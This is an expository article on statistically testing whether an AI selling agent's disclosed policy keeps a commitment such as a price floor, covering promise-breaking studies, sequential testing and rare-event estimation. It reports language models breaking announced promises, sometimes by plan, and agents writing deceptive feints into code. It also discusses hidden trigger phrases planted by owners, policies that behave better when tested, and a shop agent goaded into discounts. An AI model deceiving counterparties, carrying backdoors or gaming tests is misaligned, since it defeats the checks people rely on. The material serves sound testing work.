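# Testing whether an AI agent's disclosed policy keeps a commitment when a counterparty chooses the situation

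## What does it mean to test whether a disclosed policy keeps a commitment?

AI agents now bargain, buy and sell on behalf of people and firms. An agent's policy is the rule, today usually a trained neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The agent's owner, the person or firm behind it, may want others to be able to rely on the agent to behave in a certain way, for example never to sell below a stated price. A commitment is a condition of this kind that the policy's actions must meet in every situation the condition covers.

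The owner can only announce the commitment, or can also disclose the policy by handing over the trained network or letting others run it on inputs they choose. Anyone who runs the policy beforehand is a tester, whether that is the owner, a third party, or the counterparty, who will later deal with the agent. Testing the policy resembles ordinary software testing, except that the person who later supplies the inputs may profit from a failure.

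### How far a bare promise goes

An announcement changes what other people do only if they believe it, and experiments with language models give them reason for doubt. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, play six one-shot games in groups of three to five. In Public Goods, for example, each player holds five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally, so a player gets back less than one token for each token contributed. The researchers told the model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. For every distinct combination of announcements, they drew five answers and took the most frequent as the model's decision. On average, the decision broke the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for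 Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

That figure needs careful interpretation. The researchers assigned the promises to the models and prompted each model to maximise its payout. Many of the broken promises hurt nobody. Models broke their promises at a mean rate of 72.9% where they could gain without making the group worse off, compared with 38.4% where their gain came at the group's expense. The average also covers an exhaustive list of announcement combinations, which real encounters are unlikely to produce in those proportions.

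*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has models write their own promises. GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played the same six games in groups of five, with either one model or a mixture in each group. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw all the announcements and then chose its action. The private plans let the researchers distinguish broken promises that were planned from last-minute changes of mind, across 126 conditions with 20 trials each. In the conditions with the most broken promises, over 90% of the breaks were planned. But only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaks were planned in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which everybody loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice. The plans are also model-generated text, so they may not reflect the computation behind the action.

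For anyone relying on a promise, the variation between games matters more than the planning. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 61.9% of them in another. Llama-4-Maverick's rate of broken announcements ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Some of the broken announcements were benign. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, groups of five Llama agents repeatedly announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than the standard equilibrium would have. A good record in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the next, and it is more useful to know what the policy does in the setting at hand.

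### What an owner gains by disclosing

Disclosing an AI's policy can let a counterparty test whether the AI will keep a commitment. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example. Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI behaves, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble gets the whole $150,000. Without a way to check, Alice expects theft and declines, so neither earns anything. Bobble therefore shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to run it in a sandbox, at a cost to her of $7,000, and see whether it will cooperate.

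The game now has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone) in which they do business. If Bobble cheats with probability *p*, trusting blindly instead of checking saves Alice $7,000 but costs her $100,000 × *p* on average, so she is indifferent at *p* = 7%. Bobble earns $25,000 by playing fair and $150,000 by cheating, but only if Alice doesn't check, so Bobble is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. A cheaper check lowers the rate of cheating in proportion. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out without checking, also remains.

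Disclosure can also do damage. Kovařík and colleagues show that it leaves both sides worse off when their cooperation depends on the simulated party's privacy. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that could avert a war by letting inspectors assess its army. The inspectors would also learn the country's weak point, so it keeps them out, and the war can happen. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that discloses information only to parties whose own devices meet a condition. An owner who opens a policy to everyone lacks this protection, because a buyer who can run the policy can also look for its weak points.

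The trust game also makes checking a policy look easier than it is, because Alice pays once and learns what the AI will do in the one decision that matters. An AI agent that talks to customers faces a different decision with every message, and a single run covers only one of them.

### From readable programs to networks

The idea that agents might rely on each other's inner workings is older than language models. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit computer programs that act for them and can read each other's text. The paper's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

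| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two rational players defect and get 1 each. Now suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Tennenholtz proved that the method extends to any game and to any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to.

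Comparing the text of two programs is a brittle test, because one extra space can make a program fail it without changing how the program behaves. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* instead uses programs that run the other program, so two programs that behave alike are treated alike. Running the program is also the obvious option for neural networks. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts model weights among the "programs" of open-source game theory, but weights are hard to interpret by reading them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as millions of opaque parameters without useful structure, and notes that quite different weights can produce the same behaviour.

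Readable code does not fully remove the difficulty. Lin and colleagues note that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do. Short programs are much easier to analyze, but language models still make mistakes about them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked language models whether each of 239 short game strategies would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates, and the best model was right 88% of the time. The researchers got the correct answers by running the programs. Rice's theorem does not rule out testing a network that reads messages of limited length, because the possible inputs are finite and could in principle all be checked, but there are too many to check in practice.

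### A seller with a floor of $40

Suppose a shop publicly commits its selling agent to refusing every offer below $40 for a lamp. The shop makes this minimum public because it works only if others rely on it. A buyer who believes it and values the lamp at more than $40 has no reason to open at $25 and haggle, and a café has bought twenty lamps at $40 on the assurance that nobody else would get them for less. Negotiation research more often deals with secret minimums. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of agents' loyalty, the owner of a used Honda tells the agent to accept no less than $12,000 and never to admit that a minimum exists.

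A situation is everything the policy conditions on in one decision, including the price on offer, the wording, the conversation so far and the shop's own instructions. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller to bargain with several buyers at once. Its policy conditions on the full text of its chats with all of them, the product description, its own minimum price, every earlier bid and the number of messages it has left. Two offers of $35 in two different conversations are therefore two situations, and the policy may refuse one and accept the other.

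Language models usually sample their words at random, so the same situation can end differently on different runs. The policy therefore accepts in situation *x* with some probability *a*(*x*). The violation set contains the situations in which the offer is below $40 and *a*(*x*) exceeds a stated threshold. A threshold of zero would be too strict, because the model gives almost any reply some tiny probability, and nearly every low offer would count as a violation.

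A tester samples situations from a test distribution *D*, which sets the probability of each situation. The violation rate is the probability of a violation in a situation drawn from *D*. It equals the average of *a*(*x*) under *D*, with offers of $40 or more counted as zero. Suppose *D* gives equal probability to 1,000 messages that all offer less than $40, and the policy always accepts two of them, accepts another four half the time and refuses the rest. The violation rate is then (2 + 4 × ½) / 1,000, or 0.4%. The violation set contains six messages if the threshold is 1% and two if it is 90%.

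A distributional guarantee states that the violation rate under *D* is below some figure. A uniform guarantee bounds *a*(*x*) separately for each covered situation, no matter who picks it. Testing every situation would establish a uniform guarantee, and this is feasible when only the price varies, since there are only 3,999 prices from one cent to $39.99. Varying the wording makes it infeasible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ fifty-word messages. Most of these are gibberish, but the policy has some response to each.

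A tester's options also depend on access. With black-box access, the tester sends in a situation and sees only the output, so estimating *a*(*x*) for a single message may take many runs. With white-box access, the tester can also see the weights and activations, and can use them to calculate which small changes to a message would make acceptance more likely. A shop might give buyers black-box access through a web page and reserve white-box access for an auditor.

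### Where situations come from, and who wants a violation

Most of the situations a selling agent sees arise from ordinary circumstances. A student might ask to pay $35 because that is what they have, without having studied the agent's policy. A tester can also generate situations with a sampler, perhaps one that inserts random prices into 200 message templates. Its output resembles real customers only as far as the tester has managed to imitate them. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an elaborate sampler for price negotiation, which draws a type of market, then the simulated partner's limit price, urgency and temperament. The benchmark put 13 agents through the same 1,800 episodes. One family of partners is labelled "adversarial" and bargains hard, but these partners follow preset parameters and do not study the agent and adapt to it.

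A buyer who chooses the situation can try out messages on the disclosed policy, find one that gets a lamp for $30, and send it. Even without disclosure, customers find weak spots. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's office lunchroom run by a modified version of its model Claude. Employees, probing playfully and by hand, goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss and talked it into giving out numerous discount codes over Slack.

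A buyer who wants a lamp for $30 has an obvious reason to hope for a violation, and the shop pays for it. But the owner may want one too. On a slow afternoon $35 is better than no sale, and the owner might like buyers to believe in the price floor while keeping a secret exception to it, say for messages that contain a certain phrase. In that case the café bears the loss. The buyer has to search for a violation, while an owner who planted one during training knows where it is and only needs testers to miss it. Deception of this kind is possible even when the policy is readable code. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed some of their agents to mislead opponents through the presentation or logic of their programs, only those agents wrote feints into their code, though they did not earn much more than their opponents.

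### Two assumptions

Any conclusion from such tests depends on the agent later using the same policy that was tested. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that even after a thorough inspection of an agent's internals, it would take considerable resources to rule out that the agent had secretly changed something relevant in its surroundings beforehand. In the lamp shop, comparing files would expose a swapped network, but not a new line in the agent's instructions or a clerk who overrides the agent and takes the $35. The whole system that decides on the offer therefore has to stay the same. Even then, the policy could recognise tests and behave better in them. Kovařík and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that the AI cannot react to being simulated.

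Testers must also be able to recognise a violation. This is fairly easy with prices, and Zhang and colleagues use a fixed rule to detect sales below an agent's limit. The rule must cover the whole deal, though. If the agent accepts $45 and gives the buyer both the lamp and a $10 voucher, the shop is left with $35, and a rule that checks only the headline price would miss the violation. Other commitments need judgement. The Honda seller's agent, for example, fails its secrecy test even if it answers that it can neither confirm nor deny a minimum. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as a reminder for tomorrow from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. Its automatic checker, validated on 400 human labels, reached an agreement of 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it erred towards false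 alarms.

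## What does a run of random tests without a violation show?

A tester who can't try every message can draw situations at random from the test distribution *D* and run the policy once on each. Suppose the lamp shop's agent is run on 3,000 such situations and never sells below $40. Its violation rate may still be above zero, because 3,000 draws can easily miss rare violations. A short calculation gives how rare they would have to be.

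### The rule of three

If the violation rate is *p*, one test passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the bound to audit a detector of AI-written text and gives 2,995 as the exact minimum number of clean tests for a limit below 0.1%.

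The 95% describes the test procedure. If the agent's violation rate were 0.1% or more, a run of 2,995 tests would show no violations at most about 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%. That probability also depends on how plausible the various rates were before testing. The tester chooses the confidence level and the tolerated rate separately. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of tests only from 2,995 to 4,603, while a tolerated rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

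### When some tests fail

If violations occur, the tester can estimate the violation rate with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. For *k* violations in *n* tests, the upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer violations would have had a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would have had the same chance. Software computes the upper end as the 97.5% quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, and the lower end as the 2.5% quantile with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1 (*RubricWorld*, 2026). With no violations, the lower end is zero.

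*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the upper end holds. The true rate can exceed the upper end only if the tester saw a count so low that its chance was under 2.5%, and counts that low come up at most 2.5% of the time.

The earlier policy, which breaks the commitment at a rate of 0.4%, would produce 12 violations on average in 3,000 tests. A tester who saw exactly 12 would get an interval from 0.21% to 0.70%, and one who saw two would get an interval from 0.008% to 0.24%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses such intervals to classify promises about a violation rate as kept, broken or undetermined. If the shop had promised a rate of at most 0.1%, the promise would count as broken after 12 violations and undetermined after two. It would also be undetermined, narrowly, after 3,000 tests without a violation, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at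 the upper end and therefore reaches 0.12%. The promise would count as kept only after 3,688 tests without a violation.

### Many situations or many repeats

Each test result depends on two random things: the situation the tester draws and the words the policy samples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the resulting variation data variance and prediction variance, respectively. A tester who draws a new situation for every run doesn't need to separate them, because each test then fails with a probability equal to the violation rate. But writing realistic new situations takes effort and rerunning old ones doesn't, so testers are tempted to reuse them.

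*Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the variance of the estimated rate when a tester runs each of *n* situations *k* times. Here *μ* is the violation rate and *σ*² is the variance of the acceptance probability *a*(*x*) from one situation to another:

Variance = (*μ* − *μ*² − *σ*²)/(*nk*) + *σ*²/*n*

Running each message more times shrinks only the first term. In the earlier example, six of the 1,000 messages can get a lamp for less than $40. The standard error of the estimated rate is 0.12 percentage points with 3,000 separately drawn messages run once each, but 1.0 percentage point with 30 messages run 100 times each. There is also an 83% chance that the 30 draws include none of the six bad messages, in which case none of the 3,000 runs shows a violation. A tester who then used *n* = 3,000 in the rule of three would report a limit of 0.1% for a policy whose rate is 0.4%. The correct *n* is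 30, and the limit is 9.5%.

Real models behave similarly. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variation in single-run scores on a coding benchmark, depending on the model. Even unlimited repeats of the same problems would not reduce this part of the variation.

New situations can also be too similar. If a sampler fills 200 message templates with random prices, 3,000 draws contain at most 200 different wordings. A policy that breaks its commitment under one particular wording will tend to fail repeatedly if that wording is among the templates drawn, and otherwise the test will miss the weakness. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that take their questions from two to ten sources, where the choice of sources can matter more than the number of questions.

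### Stopping early, and telling similar rates apart

Tests cost money, especially if a person has to judge the results, so testers want to stop once the answer is clear. A shop that requires a clean run can fail the agent at the first violation and stop. But discarding the failed run and starting again would be a mistake, because an agent that violates the commitment in 0.1% of tests has a 5% chance of a clean run of 3,000 tests, and a 64% chance of at least one clean run in 20 attempts.

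A sequential test builds the stopping rule into the calculation. The classic example is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s. The tester chooses an acceptable violation rate, say 0.1%, and an unacceptable one, say 0.4%. After every test, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at 0.4% than at 0.1%. A violation multiplies this ratio by 4, and a clean test multiplies it by 0.996/0.999, or about 0.997. To hold both kinds of error to about 5%, the tester rejects the agent when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

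An agent with no violations passes after 980 tests. Each violation adds about 460 tests to that number, and an agent with three violations in the first 400 tests fails. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, the procedure takes roughly 1,650 tests on average, while a fixed-length test needs nearly 3,000 for the same error rates. Passing is evidence against a violation rate of 0.4%, but an agent with a rate of 0.2% may well pass too.

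Telling two similar rates apart takes many tests, even with sequential testing. After *n* tests the observed rate scatters around the true rate *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If two candidate rates differ by *δ*, the scatter has to be smaller than *δ*, so *n* has to grow as *p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*². Better analysis can't avoid this, because each test shifts the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by only about *δ*²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) on average. When the true rate is 0.4%, distinguishing it from 0.5% with 5% error rates takes at least about 25,000 tests on average, and distinguishing it from 0.45% takes about 91,000. A clean run needs far fewer tests, only about 3/*δ*, because it compares a rate of *δ* with zero.

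### From a rate to a number of broken deals

The expected number of violations is the violation rate times the number of deals. The table gives this number using the upper limit on the rate after a run without a violation, assuming one decision per deal. If each deal takes five decisions, the figures are up to five times as high.

| Clean tests | 95% limit on the rate | Expected violations in 10,000 deals, at most | In 10 million deals, at most |
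|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 1 |

The tester needs about three tests without a violation for every deal the agent will make to bring the limit down to one expected violation. At one cent per run, 3,000 tests cost $30, which even a lamp shop can easily afford. Thirty million tests cost $300,000, which makes sense only for a firm with a great many deals at stake. Methods that steer tests towards likely violations can need fewer runs.

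### The argument over ultra-reliable software

The same arithmetic applies in aviation, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they show that if all one knows about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. Engineers would therefore have to test a program for a billion hours without a failure to establish even a 50% chance that it will run for a billion more.

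In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated test times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, a single failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

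The argument applies only partly to a selling agent. Butler and Finelli concede that testers can quantify very high reliability when a system receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. In their calculation, a system that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test needs 16 days of testing instead of a million years. They set such systems aside because flight control isn't one of them, but a shop's agent may be. Customers take minutes to reply, while a tester can run thousands of copies at once on prepared messages. Three million tests are therefore feasible for a selling agent, whereas 275 million miles of test driving are not feasible for a car.

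### Starting from prior evidence

A tester usually has some earlier evidence, and a Bayesian analysis can count it towards the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs only one modest statement of prior confidence from the assessor, such as 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car. With 90% prior confidence, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million.

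The same method works for the shop. Suppose a tester is 90% confident beforehand that the agent's violation rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts 90% on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10% on a rate just above 0.1%. The odds in the agent's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each clean test multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, so about 830 tests are enough. A tester with 10% prior confidence starts from odds of 1 to 9 and needs about 5,700 tests, nearly twice the number given by the rule of three. Neither tester can use this method to support a claim stricter than 1 in 10,000, however many clean tests follow.

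The saving is only as well justified as the prior. Zhao and colleagues would base the prior on simulations, on the record of similar systems and, above all, on simple safety components that engineers can verify by conventional means. A few lines of ordinary code that block any order below $40 would be such a component. A good record provides weaker support than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five good agents from the same developer would justify 86% confidence in the sixth, provided that the sixth is similar to them. There is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

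A strong prior can also account for nearly all of an observer's confidence after a test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of surviving a million. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test began. When an agent's owner might profit from a hidden exception, the owner's account of how carefully it trained the agent is a poor basis for a prior, because the café that bought its lamps at $40 wanted tests to avoid relying on the owner's word.

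### What has to hold for the numbers to apply

Every figure so far requires independent tests, a policy that stays the same, and future situations that come from the test distribution.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much the evidence from passed tests can depend on whether the tests are independent. In their model, each outcome makes the same outcome more likely on the next test. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first outcome, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999. They also consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that outcomes are positively correlated. As the system passes more tests without failing any, the confidence this assessor can safely claim rises at first, then falls towards zero. A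 very long run without failures starts to look less like a sign of reliability and more like a sign that the tests are too easy or the checker misses failures.

Changing the policy also requires much more testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing an update requires. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% confident that the new one is no worse needs another 19 million, and one who is 80% confident needs 170 million. A shop that rents its model from a provider may not notice an update. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, warns that drift between versions looks like random noise, so auditors have to test for it.

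Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another because its users do different things with it. Messages collected from the shop's spring customers may be a poor guide to those sent during the Christmas rush, and a buyer who composes a message to get a lamp for $30 isn't drawing from the test distribution *D* at all.

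## How can very rare violations be estimated from fewer tests?

Three million tests without a violation can rule out a violation rate of one in a million. But if that is the actual rate, three million tests will produce only about three violations, too few for a good estimate. Engineers and physicists have long estimated rare events from far fewer runs. They steer the runs towards the event and correct the estimate for the steering, or they extrapolate from the runs that came closest to it. Both methods aim to estimate a probability, which a search for individual violations doesn't provide.

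*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this problem for language models as low-probability estimation. Given the network itself and a formally specified distribution of inputs, the tester estimates the probability that the output has some yes-or-no property, even when that probability is too small for random sampling to reveal. Part of the motivation is that a rare failure can become common when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and argued that methods with white-box access are more promising for such cases.

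Wu and Hilton had their models always choose the most likely next word, so only the input varied. Several later methods instead hold the message fixed and estimate the acceptance probability *a*(*x*). An estimate of the lamp agent's violation rate must account for randomness in both the messages and the replies.

### Importance sampling

A tester who suspects that certain messages cause trouble can test them more often than they would come up under the test distribution *D*, and then count each violation for less. The tester's own distribution *q* is called the proposal. With *a*(*x*) set to zero for offers of $40 or more, the violation rate is

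Σ *D*(*x*) *a*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*D*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *a*(*x*)

The tester therefore draws *n* messages from *q*, runs the agent once on each, adds up the weights *D*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of the runs that end in a violation, and divides by *n*. This estimate is right on average as long as *q* gives some probability to every message that can lead to a violation.

Suppose one message in 10,000 mentions a bereavement, and the agent sells below $40 in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The violation rate is then one in a million. The tester mentions a bereavement in half the test messages, 5,000 times as often as under *D*, so each violation counts as 1/5,000 of a violation. In 3,000 tests, about 1,500 messages mention a bereavement and about 15 lead to a violation. The estimate is 15 × (1/5,000) / 3,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 26% of the estimate. Plain sampling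 would need about 15 million tests to produce as many violations.

Now suppose that, without the tester knowing, the agent also breaks the commitment in nine of every million messages that don't mention a bereavement. The true rate is then ten in a million. The 1,500 other messages in the test have only a 1.3% chance of showing one of these violations. Nearly 99% of the time, the tester will again estimate about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate, with the same reassuring standard error. In the remaining cases, a single extra violation counts double and raises the estimate to about 670 in a million. The method is still right on average, but only because these rare, large overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

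### Proposals for what the agent writes

A tester can write messages about bereavements by hand, but has to change the model to make an agent more likely to write a particular kind of reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this by activation steering. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on safe and unsafe examples, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding that difference to the activations while the model writes makes unsafe replies more common. They then weighted each unsafe reply in proportion to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

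Strong steering produces more unsafe replies but also less typical ones, which makes the weights erratic. To counter this, Angell and colleagues blended the steered model's word probabilities with the original's, or let the original model take over after the first few words. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, across five open models from Llama-3.2-1B to Phi-4, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The reference figures came from 10,000 plain samples per request, so they can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000.

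An estimate for one message may not hold for a close variant. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to elicit a harmful reply. For one request, the probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording.

Steering also requires examples of the behaviour, which are hard to collect if it occurs once in a hundred million replies. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. In each round, the copy writes a batch of replies and is then trained to raise a surrogate, a smooth signal whose increase tends to make the event more likely. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the word's average log-probability across positions. A penalty keeps the copy close to the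 original model and increases when the importance weights of the sampled replies become too uneven.

The reason for the penalty is visible in the variance of an importance-sampling estimate from *N* samples:

Variance = (*μ*²/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *χ*²/*r*]

Here *μ* is the true probability and *r* is the probability of the event under the proposal. *χ*² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of the different ways the event can happen, and is zero if it raises them all by the same factor. In the first bereavement example, *r* is 0.5% and *χ*² is zero, which gives the standard error of 26%. With the overlooked violations, *χ*² is very large and the true standard error is nearly eight times the violation rate.

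Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, down to 10⁻⁹. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling would need 92 million. Even including training, it reduced the computation for such events by a factor of more than 800 on average. With only 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15.

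How much computation the method saves depends on how rare and how simple the event is. When the event was three words appearing in a set order, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, training made the method use more than twice as much computation as plain sampling. When the probability was about 1 in a million, plain sampling used 35 times as much computation as the method. The surrogate also has to cover every important route to the event. If it favours one way of accepting a low offer, training can make the other ways rarer, and the penalty cannot restore them.

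### Multilevel splitting

Instead of choosing a proposal in advance, a tester can approach a rare event in stages. The tester needs a score *s* that rises as a situation gets closer to a violation, and sets levels *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … < *L*ₖ, the last of which marks the event itself. The small probability is then a product of larger ones:

P(*s* ≥ *L*ₖ) = P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ *L*ₖ | *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁)

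Suppose the violation set contains the low offers that the agent accepts with more than 1% probability, and one message in a million drawn from *D* belongs to it. The acceptance probability itself can serve as the score, with offers of $40 or more scored at zero. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 messages from *D* and set the first level at the score that the top 100 reach.
2. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 messages again.
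3. Make many small random changes to each copy. Reject any change that takes the score below the level, and accept the rest at rates that keep the messages distributed as they would be under *D* above that level.
4. Set the next level at the score that the new top 100 reach, and repeat from step 2.

Each stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1, so if the sixth level equals the 1% threshold, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 20 changes per copy at each stage, the procedure takes 1,000 + 5 × 20,000 = 101,000 evaluations. If the changes make the copies effectively independent, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million evaluations for the same precision, roughly 180 times as many.

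This method can miss a violation if the messages that lead to it score poorly at earlier levels. Suppose the agent gives in to fake legal notices, but a half-finished legal notice scores no better than any other message. The tester will discard those drafts at the first level and keep messages that score higher, such as sad stories. Small changes rarely turn a sad story into a legal notice, so the tester may never get back to legal notices at later levels.

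Small changes are also hard to make in text, because swapping one word can change the score abruptly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this by splitting in activation space. They fit a probability distribution to the 512 activations from which a small transformer computes its next word, then make small changes to these activations instead of the text. The score is how far the target word is ahead of or behind the most likely alternative.

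Their test used Wu and Hilton's benchmark of eight input distributions and transformers with one, two and four layers. The target words had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton had obtained the reference values from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, which yields only about four hits for an event with probability 10⁻⁹. Splitting had less bias than the best earlier activation method and a lower squared error on a logarithmic scale at all three model sizes. But accuracy varied widely between target words. The spread of the estimators' errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so a single estimate could still be badly wrong.

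Two earlier methods failed on the same benchmark. One of them, importance sampling over input texts, often found no text that produced the rarest words, so its estimate was exactly zero. Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's own comparison, but they had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. A tester of a real policy would not know those probabilities.

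The other method, quadratic logit decomposition, never returned zero. It splits each input's activations into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, so a thousand inputs yield a million artificial ones. The procedure is valid only if the two parts are independent, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest words. In the shop, this would be like pairing the tone of every message with the price in every other. If angry customers rarely offer $39, the artificial messages will contain too many angry $39 offers. Parulekar and Liu's own method partly shares this problem, since its fitted distribution also treats the rescaled activations as independent. Some of the activations it reaches may also correspond to no possible text.

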